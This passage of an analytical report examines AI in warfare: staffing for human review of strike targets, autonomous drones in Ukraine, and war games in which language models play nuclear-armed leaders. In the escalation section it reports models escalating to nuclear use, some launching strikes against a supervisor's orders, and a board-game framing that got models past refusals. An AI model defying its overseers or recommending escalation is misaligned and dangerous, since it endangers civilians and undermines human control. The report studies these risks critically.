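If three people each spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work takes 1,500 hours. Finishing in a day would take about 188 people, each working one eight-hour shift, with about 63 on duty at any time. The table compares this with lighter checks and with a staff that has a week to prepare.

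| Check on each of 1,000 targets | Total work | At work round the clock for one day | At work round the clock for one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, 30 minutes each | 1,500 hours | 63 people | 9 people |
| One person, 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 people | 3 people |
| One person, 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Less than one | Less than one |

At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve the whole first day's list in under six hours, which would keep a human in the loop for every strike.

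A large military can easily staff a more careful check. Even the 250 targets a day that Israel reported would need only about 16 people working at a time, and Israel's target division had hundreds of members. With a week's notice, nine people at a time could have reviewed the whole first day's list for Iran. A force with enough people overall can still be overwhelmed by the number of targets if it assigns too few people to check them.

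The Pentagon under Hegseth cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times. Working eight hours a day, ten people could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in just over six days, while one person would need about 63 days. Officials cited by Bloomberg said it was unclear whether a review by Centcom's team would have raised doubts about the school.

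Adding reviewers helps only if they can find different mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and each reviewer notices half of the errors. Three independent reviewers would together miss an eighth of them, or two or three targets. But if all three read the same file and nothing in it reveals the errors, they would miss all 20. A recent satellite photograph might have revealed more in five minutes than the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry on Minab would have in an hour and a half.

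At a higher pace, the number of reviewers would limit how many targets people could check. Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on military AI, writes that the United States reportedly aims to carry out 1,000 strikes in one hour. If the force could not examine the targets beforehand, it would need 1,500 people working throughout that hour to give each target the same three reviews. Reviewing targets in advance would solve this for bridges and bases but not for mobile launchers, because nobody can verify hours ahead where a launcher will be.

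Hehir also points out that the law of war weighs civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time. If each of 1,000 strikes lawfully killed ten civilians, 10,000 would die without anyone breaking the rule of proportionality. Software that finds more lawful targets can therefore increase the total harm even if every entry on its list is correct, and a reviewer who checks one strike at a time, however carefully, would have no reason to object.

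Witnesses raised such concerns on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. They said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, who could have explained what a reviewer sees on the screen and how long a review usually takes.

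### Whether faster analysis can leave more time for care

Supporters of these systems argue that software can take over the searching and leave people more time to judge. In the Georgetown comparison, the 18th Airborne Corps needed 1,980 fewer people. If those people had checked targets instead, they could have completed the 1,500 hours of review for the first day in Iran in about 45 minutes each. This is a rough estimate, since it combines figures for two organisations and assumes that all these people could do the work.

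Software could also do some of the checking. A program can compare this year's satellite image of a building with one from ten years ago for every entry on a list, and in Minab this could have revealed the new walls and the playground. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, how many false alarms it raised or how many errors it missed.

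Israeli officials make a similar claim about civilians near a target. A senior military source said the army uses an algorithm to estimate how many people remain in a building before a strike and shows the result as green, yellow or red. He called the estimates very accurate. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 doubts the general claim of precision and points to the widespread flattening of urban areas with heavy explosive weapons. The two claims only partly conflict, because an army can count the people in a building correctly and still decide to bomb it.

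People also make terrible mistakes without a long machine-made target list. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after a misidentification, and the Biden administration built up the civilian-harm teams in response. A fair test of AI would compare its error rate with that of a staff working without it under the same pressure. Minab doesn't allow that comparison, because one disaster among more than 1,000 targets does not show how many other errors there were or how many a staff without AI would have made.

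Whether commanders use the time AI saves to take more care depends on their priorities, and American policy has favoured speed. In its AI strategy, as quoted by CNA, the Pentagon describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. Jones and Kinsella write that the Trump administration has sidelined and dismissed lawyers who advised on targeting. In the Iran campaign, staff prepared target lists in minutes but still had a compressed schedule for finalising the targets.

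The US military may not keep the records needed to test whether AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong people more or less often than other strikes. In February 2024 an American air strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. CNA reports that the military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

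## Drones that attack without a radio link in the war in Ukraine

An officer using Maven or Lavender can refuse a strike, but a drone pilot in Ukraine may lose that ability mid-flight because jamming can cut the radio link before the drone reaches its target. Both armies have responded by moving some of the pilot's work to a small computer on the drone.

### Why jamming matters more than reaction speed

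Many attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Jammers drown out the pilot's commands with radio noise, and other transmitters block satellite navigation or send false positions. Jamming makes thousands of drones crash early, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, which relays a Reuters report.

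Jamming works best at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the jammer. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer, the pilot's signal has travelled 50 times as far, so the jammer can match it with 1/2,500 of the transmitting power. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

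IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device became obsolete within three months. The team's latest product, a neural network, navigates by camera so that a drone can continue after losing every radio and satellite signal.

Other crews avoid jamming without AI by steering the drone through a thin glass fibre that unspools behind it. Russian bloggers cited by the Institute for the Study of War claim that fibre-optic versions of the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, can fly 20 or even 40 kilometres. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs the company A19Lab, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual cases. Fibre's success suggests that slow human reactions were not the main problem, since a pilot reacts no faster through a cable than over a radio.

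Jamming may also push long-range weapons toward attacking without a radio link. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, said in an interview that he expects jamming to cover all of Russia eventually, so Ukraine's long-range drones will need another way to find their targets (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026).

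### From launch to the final dive

Before launch, the crew programs the drone with waypoints and, in the most automated versions, a type of target. In flight, the drone can follow the waypoints and correct its course by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain.

With *terminal guidance*, the pilot marks an object in the video as the drone approaches. The software then finds that object in each new frame and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses the video feed. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) puts this phase at the final several hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. According to Trench Art, short-range FPV drones began to carry this guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

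A drone that searches for its own target does not need a pilot to mark one. Its software compares the camera image with the kinds of object its developers trained it to recognise, and the drone attacks when the software finds a match.

| Step | Radio-controlled drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | Pilot | Pilot or software | Software |
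| Choosing the object to hit | Pilot | Pilot | Software, within limits set before launch |
| Final dive | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Calling off the attack | Pilot, while the link works | Pilot, while the link works | Nobody, if there is no link |

Terminal guidance completes an attack that a person has chosen, so it weakens human control mainly by making that choice hard to reverse. A drone that searches for its own targets makes the choice instead of a person. In 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own.

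Ukraine's Hornet drone may now choose its own targets. Nick Brown of the defence-information company Janes said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them to the military targets they find (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). However, The Strategist describes the Hornet as having "autonomous terminal lock guidance", which could mean that a pilot still chooses the target. The same model might work either way, depending on its software and whether it still has a radio link.

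### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 1 July 2026 Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had struck a Ukrainian facility. Two days later he warned that Russia was using the AI version "en masse" around the southern city of Zaporizhzhia and that a drone detector, which works by picking up radio signals, "no longer saves you" (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

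On 6 July about six drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded that day. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. They were running for shelter, according to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026).

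The fullest account is a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that Russian operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left its software to choose what to hit there. They believe its developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to steer around a building near the station and exploded before reaching a tank.

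Evidence suggests that nobody was flying the drone. None of the drones in its group transmitted radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also transmit no radio signals, but Meduza's account mentions no cable or spool.

This does not show that the software chose its own target, because a drone without an antenna could simply follow a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The terrain pictures that investigators found in its memory fit that explanation, since a drone can use them to stay on course. The claim that the drone selected its target depends on the code, which the investigators read from an unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. They said the code showed the kinds of object the drone was supposed to attack.

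Reporters photographed such computers in the wreckage of two other Russian drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its product. Meduza notes that the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. There is strong evidence that no operator steered that drone, but the claim that software selected the tank depends largely on Ukrainian specialists, whose government has an interest in exposing Russian attacks on civilians. Publishing the code would let outsiders check the specialists' conclusion.

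### Why "first" needs qualifying

Moffett calls the strike the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. The Insider makes a narrower claim, that these were the first civilian deaths from this kind of Russian system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe they were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Washington research centre CSIS, told the New York Times that the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed.

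Even the narrow claims may be wrong. In April, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* had already judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and had kept developing it despite civilian casualties. In May, analysts linked V2Us to attacks on petrol stations, and the mayor of Kharkiv said five stations in his city were damaged on 3 May alone, according to 24 Kanal's *Оккупанты целятся по АЗС* (2026).

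Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones killed Russian troops in a 2024 test with no human direction. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the test used ten drones near Chasiv Yar and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. The drones sent back no video, so any proof of the deaths would have to come from another source, such as a second drone or troops who reached the site.

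The answer also depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. The American definition covers systems like the Patriot battery in automatic mode that killed an American pilot in 2003 when nobody meant to fire. The new element in Zaporizhzhia seems to be the combination of a cheap drone, image recognition on the ground and no way for anyone to intervene.

### How many drones there are, and how often they hit

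The best-known figures are from early 2025. Bondar estimated that Ukraine had obtained about 10,000 AI-guided drones, or 0.5 per cent of its drone purchases, and that it wanted to raise the share to half, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Each was supposedly three or four times as likely to hit its target as a drone steered by radio. The article describes the plan as a twelve-fold increase in killing power, but its percentages imply a total of about two million drones both before and after. Making half of them three or four times as accurate would multiply the number of hits by 2 to 2.5. The increase was an ambition, and the figures mostly concern drones that finish attacks chosen by people.

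The evidence on how widely each side uses drones that search on their own is harder to reconcile. Beskrestnov wrote of mass use in July, but he had also described autonomous target selection as in early combat tests on both sides. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports up to ten Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, including those without AI. "Mass" use there can therefore have meant only a few AI drones a day. By September, Beskrestnov said that Russia had put AI on its cheapest drone "across the entire frontline", while Ukraine had prototypes but no comparably cheap aircraft to carry it. The Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars, and buyers in Russia can get it through intermediaries, although Nvidia does not sell it there.

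Ukraine officially says it does not field systems that choose and attack targets without human involvement. But Meduza reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Crimea. It adds that nobody has reported deaths from these tests. Small Wars Journal states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the wide use of terminal guidance unless the ban covers only the choice of target.

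Hit rates are even less certain. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, cites Russia's claim that 77.7 per cent of its Lancet drones hit their targets by mid-2024. That figure means little unless we know whether it counts drones that crashed on the way or hit decoys. A Ukrainian pilot who struck what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away told Reuters that he could not have reached it without AI guidance, but one success does not establish a hit rate. Another user, named only as Bohdan, told Euromaidan Press that AI guidance works poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground.

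Residents of Zaporizhzhia have begun hanging plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that the drones' software will not recognise the shape, according to 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. Nobody has published a test of whether this works. Developers could train the software on pictures of covered tanks, though a drone trained to attack anything under a sheet would make more mistakes.

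### Interceptors and swarms

If a drone has no link to jam, defenders have to destroy it or block its path. Around the time of the petrol station attack, Ukrainian crews used interceptor drones to shoot down an AI Molniya drone over Zaporizhzhia. Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional military administration, called it the first such success. The interceptors came from General Cherry, a Ukrainian company that is also competing for Pentagon business.

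Euromaidan Press reports that the company's interceptors accounted for 43 per cent of the Molniyas Ukraine brought down in March. That figure excludes Molniyas that got through, and it predates the reports of Molniyas without antennas. These emit no radio signal and are difficult to see on radar, so crews may have less time to launch an interceptor.

A *swarm* is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, often so that one person can oversee many of them. Jamming makes coordination difficult because the drones normally share information by radio. CSIS reports that V2Us appear to recognise visual markings on one another and use them to fly as a group. This could help them arrive together, but it is not evidence that they can divide up targets or change a plan. It is unclear from published accounts how far the ten drones in Kokhanovskyy's test and the six over Zaporizhzhia coordinated.

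Even with a working link, oversight gets harder as the number of drones grows. If six drones reach their targets within 30 seconds of one another, one person has five seconds to approve each attack. The supervisor could tell some drones to wait, but waiting would drain their batteries and expose them to enemy fire. Without a link, nobody oversees the drones after launch, however few there are.

### Faster strikes and a slow front

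Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, thinks the war in Ukraine is already being fought "at machine speed". Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that the advantage goes to whoever decides faster. Single attacks have probably become quicker, because an armed drone that finds a target can strike it at once, whereas a scout working with artillery must report the location and wait for the guns to fire.

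Although drones can strike quickly, the front has moved slowly for most of the time since late 2022. Quick strikes may help explain the slow advance, because troops and vehicles that gather for an attack become easy targets. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War rejects the word "stalemate" because Ukrainian drones are pushing Russian supply lines farther from the front. This effect on the war develops over months.

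Autonomy in the drone itself saves little time because, as with cruise missiles, the flight takes up most of the attack. On a 20-kilometre flight at 100 kilometres an hour, saving the ten seconds a pilot would take to choose a target shortens the attack by about 1 per cent. The larger gain is that the drone can reach its target without a radio link. Drones searching for propane tanks also don't respond to the enemy's machines, so they don't create the loop of automatic reactions that a flash war would require.

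The war in Ukraine therefore provides little evidence for the hyperwar forecast so far, but it cannot disprove it. Drones that search for their own targets are still new there, and two armies whose swarms fought each other directly might behave quite differently.

### What a person can decide before launch

The crew of a drone that searches for targets can still limit where it flies, how long it looks and what it attacks, much as a ship's captain can set limits on missile defences. Beskrestnov gives the example of instructing a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse that matches a picture, which doesn't establish whose warehouse it is or who is inside.

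The larger the area a drone searches, the more harmless objects its software could mistake for a target. Suppose it makes that mistake with one harmless object in 1,000. The chance that the drone attacks one of them is about 2 per cent if it passes 20 before its intended target, and 39 per cent if it passes 500. A real drone's errors would also depend on light, weather and how closely the scene resembled its training pictures.

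A time limit keeps the crew's information from getting too old. People can walk into a petrol station within minutes, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 24 minutes to cover the Molniya's declared range of 40 kilometres, and more than an hour and a half to fly 100 miles.

Limits on target type help only if the type is a good guide to what an attacker may lawfully hit. Propane tanks, unlike tank hulls, usually do not belong to an army. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks autonomous weapons may work in open sea or at high altitude, but not in close combat on the ground, where a person crouching by a road might be hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, does not claim that people are reliable. In Afghanistan in 2009 he authorised fire on the wrong position,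 and two of his own men were wounded.

Requiring a person to choose exactly what the drone hit might not have saved the people in Zaporizhzhia. If the account of the attack is right, operators had already decided to send the drone to a petrol station. A pilot might have steered around the building and hit the propane, which could have killed more people, or might have seen people running and turned away. A rule against attacking civilian petrol stations would have addressed the decision to send the drone there.

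Once the link is gone, nobody can cancel the attack if civilians appear, though the rule of precautions may require it. The attackers also lose the live video and operator logs that investigators would use to establish what happened, as Small Wars Journal notes. An onboard recording might survive a failed attack, but the intercepted Molniya had a separate detonation circuit meant to destroy the drone when someone opened its top cover.

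If a military programmed its drones to abandon an attack whenever they lost contact with a person, the enemy could stop them all with a jammer. Both armies automated their drones because of jamming.

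## What war games and language-model experiments show about escalation

The war in Ukraine has not shown how two automated forces would react to each other. Horowitz (2026) also acknowledges, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that there is too little evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability, the condition in which rivals feel no pressure to strike first. Researchers have therefore turned to games. In some, people command imaginary automated forces, and in others, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the national leaders.

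### A war game with automated forces

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players could choose how much their forces did on their own, and they changed that setting to show the other side their resolve.

RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately does something that the other finds more threatening than the first expected. Players' use of machine control to signal determination may have contributed, because it removes the pause in which a person could ask whether the enemy's last move was an attack, an accident or a signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

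A single war game can suggest how machine speed might lead to escalation, but not how often it would. One escalation in one game is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 3 to 100 per cent. Without comparison games in which similar players face the same crisis with slower machines, nobody can tell whether the players would have escalated anyway. The designers also have to decide how machines that don't exist yet would behave, so their assumptions affect the result.

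### Early experiments with language models

A language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times, which no group of officials would do. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, make decisions for simulated countries, while another model described the consequences. The options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions remained more common. Violent or nuclear escalation was rare but occurred with most of the models.

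Those models are long out of date. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, to find out whether models are more aggressive than the people they might advise. The players first decided how American forces should use a new automatic weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to recommend a response. The game had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details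 of the scenario changed. The experts had nothing real at stake, so they may have behaved differently from officials in an actual crisis.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

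On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, hidden from the models. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450, a nuclear threat against major cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

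The table shows how often each model reached these levels in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached at least 450. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the count also includes the threats at 850 and 950, which, as described, do not involve firing any weapons. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be lower. Claude started no all-out wars in its 14 games, but this offers limited reassurance, because a model that starts one in a fifth of its games on average could still play 14 without starting any.

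Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because of a rule that simulates accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three steps. Only the side responsible learned that the escalation was unintended.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, based on the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions.

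Opponents de-escalated after nuclear-level actions only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

### How the rules and the wording affect the results

The scoring may explain much of this, because it gave a player trying to win a strong reason to escalate further than its opponent and almost no reason to back down. After each turn, the side that had taken the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession would therefore lose ground unless its opponent conceded even more. Nuclear fighting destroyed both sides' forces, but the rules included no separate penalty for killing civilians.

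Some of the scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. Under the instructions for one, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and failing to act first meant certain destruction. Gemini's choice of all-out war, by turn 4, came in this scenario. Escalation under such instructions may simply reflect the premises they contain.

The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't explain everything. In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost all four of its games against the other models. Payne suggests that training it to give answers people approve of made it reluctant to escalate, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

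Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a scenario that made escalation as rewarding as possible. The models advised a country that had the only nuclear weapons, risked no retaliation and would win at once if it launched. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, including the decision to arm the weapons, so each model made only the final move. Touchent also presented the task as a board game, because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The game framing got the models to answer, but it also implied that nobody would die.

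Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version. Others were sensitive to changes unrelated to strategy. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

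### A contrary result from 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and tested eight models on thousands of variations, asking each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. It made only one move, had no opponent and received no score.

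Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

All three recent experiments included GPT-5.2, which makes the effect of their design easy to see.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Nuclear result |
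|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play up to 40 turns against a rival, gaining territory by taking the higher action | Reached level 450 or above in 64% of appearances |
| Touchent | Make one final move, with a launch certain to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the version |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five options, with no score | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Game length explains part of the gap between the first and last rows, because a longer game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 11 turns with deadlines and 22 without. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the other turns, it would use them at least once in 20 per cent of 11-turn games and 36 per cent of 22-turn games. But GPT-5.2 reached 450 in all its games with deadlines, so the different rules and the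 presence of an opponent probably mattered too. A claim that GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the game.

The new benchmark's fixed options exclude much of what diplomats do, such as making conditional offers or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to one. The benchmark also lacks human answers for comparison, so the results can't show whether 8 or 23 per cent is high.

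The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Two staff officers asking the same question might therefore get different advice on whether to make a nuclear threat. Nuclear options also made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States, though Jensen and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

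Repeating a question would reveal a model's inconsistency but not which answer was better. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and chose nuclear use most often.

### Whether speed itself causes escalation

The language-model experiments test whether models choose aggressive actions, but not the flash-war argument that faster decisions cause escalation. Horowitz likewise lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare separately from other dangers, such as accidents and machine miscalculation.

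Payne's deadlines come closest to testing time pressure. The median of the highest escalation levels GPT-5.2 reached in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and it won six of its eight games with a deadline. But the deadlines were 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the models could reason at length on each turn. They wrote about 780,000 words in all, or some 2,400 per turn for the two sides together. A leader with ten seconds to decide faces a different problem from one who has plenty of time to think but knows that this is the last move.

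Another reason a known last turn can encourage escalation is that the other side can't retaliate afterwards. In one such game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" its losses. That also meant its opponent would have no later turn in which to retaliate for a nuclear strike.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which included threats of a first strike and the overthrow of the government, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario with no enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate. Those rounds would be a closer comparison, but he gives no figures for them, and his list of games without deadlines doesn't include that scenario.

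None of the other escalation experiments described here varied the time available for a decision. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games held in 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test gave participants only seconds to decide, but the participants had no opponent to provoke.

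The models' games show that escalation doesn't require haste. Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 after long written analysis, and in Touchent's experiment an instruction to analyse the position fully in English made launches more common. More time may not help a decision-maker much if the reasoning is poor or the rules reward attack. It could still help people, who can use it to telephone the other side, check a sensor reading or consult someone who disagrees.

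### An experiment that would isolate speed

To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to use the same machines and vary only the time between rounds. In each game, two teams of experienced officers could supervise opposing automated forces that run identical software, and could stop or redirect their forces at any point. The organisers would randomly set the time between rounds at ten seconds or ten minutes, and would keep the number of rounds, the information on the screen, the options and the scoring the same. Half the games at each speed could include a false sensor report, to see whether the teams catch it.

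The organisers should also run games without people. The software would follow the same rules at either speed, so these games should end the same way. If only the supervised games ended worse at ten seconds, the likely reason would be that people had too little time to intervene.

To identify inadvertent escalation, the organisers would need to know what each team expected its moves to cause. Asking during a ten-second round would slow it down, so they would have to replay the game with the players afterwards.

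Repeating the experiment with more aggressive software would separate the effect of speed from the effect of the machines' choices. The table gives invented results for the share of games that escalate past a limit the organisers set beforehand.

| Software | Ten minutes between rounds | Ten seconds between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 10% | 10% |
| Aggressive | 30% | 60% |

In this example, aggressive software adds 20 percentage points even at the slow pace. Speed adds another 30 points, but only when the software is aggressive. A military that got such results could concentrate on testing how its software responds to provocation. If restrained software also became dangerous at ten seconds, better software would not be enough, and the military would need to build in delays or keep the forces apart.

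A third comparison would run every game for one hour. The forces would have 360 exchanges if rounds were ten seconds apart, but only six if they were ten minutes apart. This would test whether the extra rounds are dangerous in themselves.

The main obstacle is the number of games needed. If 20 per cent of slow games and 40 per cent of fast ones escalated, the organisers would need about 80 games at each speed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each of those 160 games would need two teams of officers, and testing a second kind of software would require more games. A human team can play more than one opponent. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), one group playing China responded separately to a council of people and a council run by AI. Language models could play all 160 games cheaply, but the results could not show how officers behave with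 ten seconds to decide.

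## Nuclear warning and the pledge to keep people in the decision

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to judge within minutes whether a computer had detected the start of a nuclear war. He was on duty at Serpukhov-15, south of Moscow, where his crew ran the satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The Soviet military had formally accepted the system only nine months earlier.

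In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalls a siren and a red screen with the word "launch". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. The screen changed to "missile strike", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". No rule limited how long Petrov could think, but every second he took left his leaders with less time. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He did not know he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed.

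Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. It had supposedly passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, and he was not sure that a real alert could have passed them all in those conditions. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely and did not believe the United States would start one with so few missiles. He also knew that the new system gave false alarms, and the crew's visual check of the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. A military commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

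### What Petrov's judgement decided

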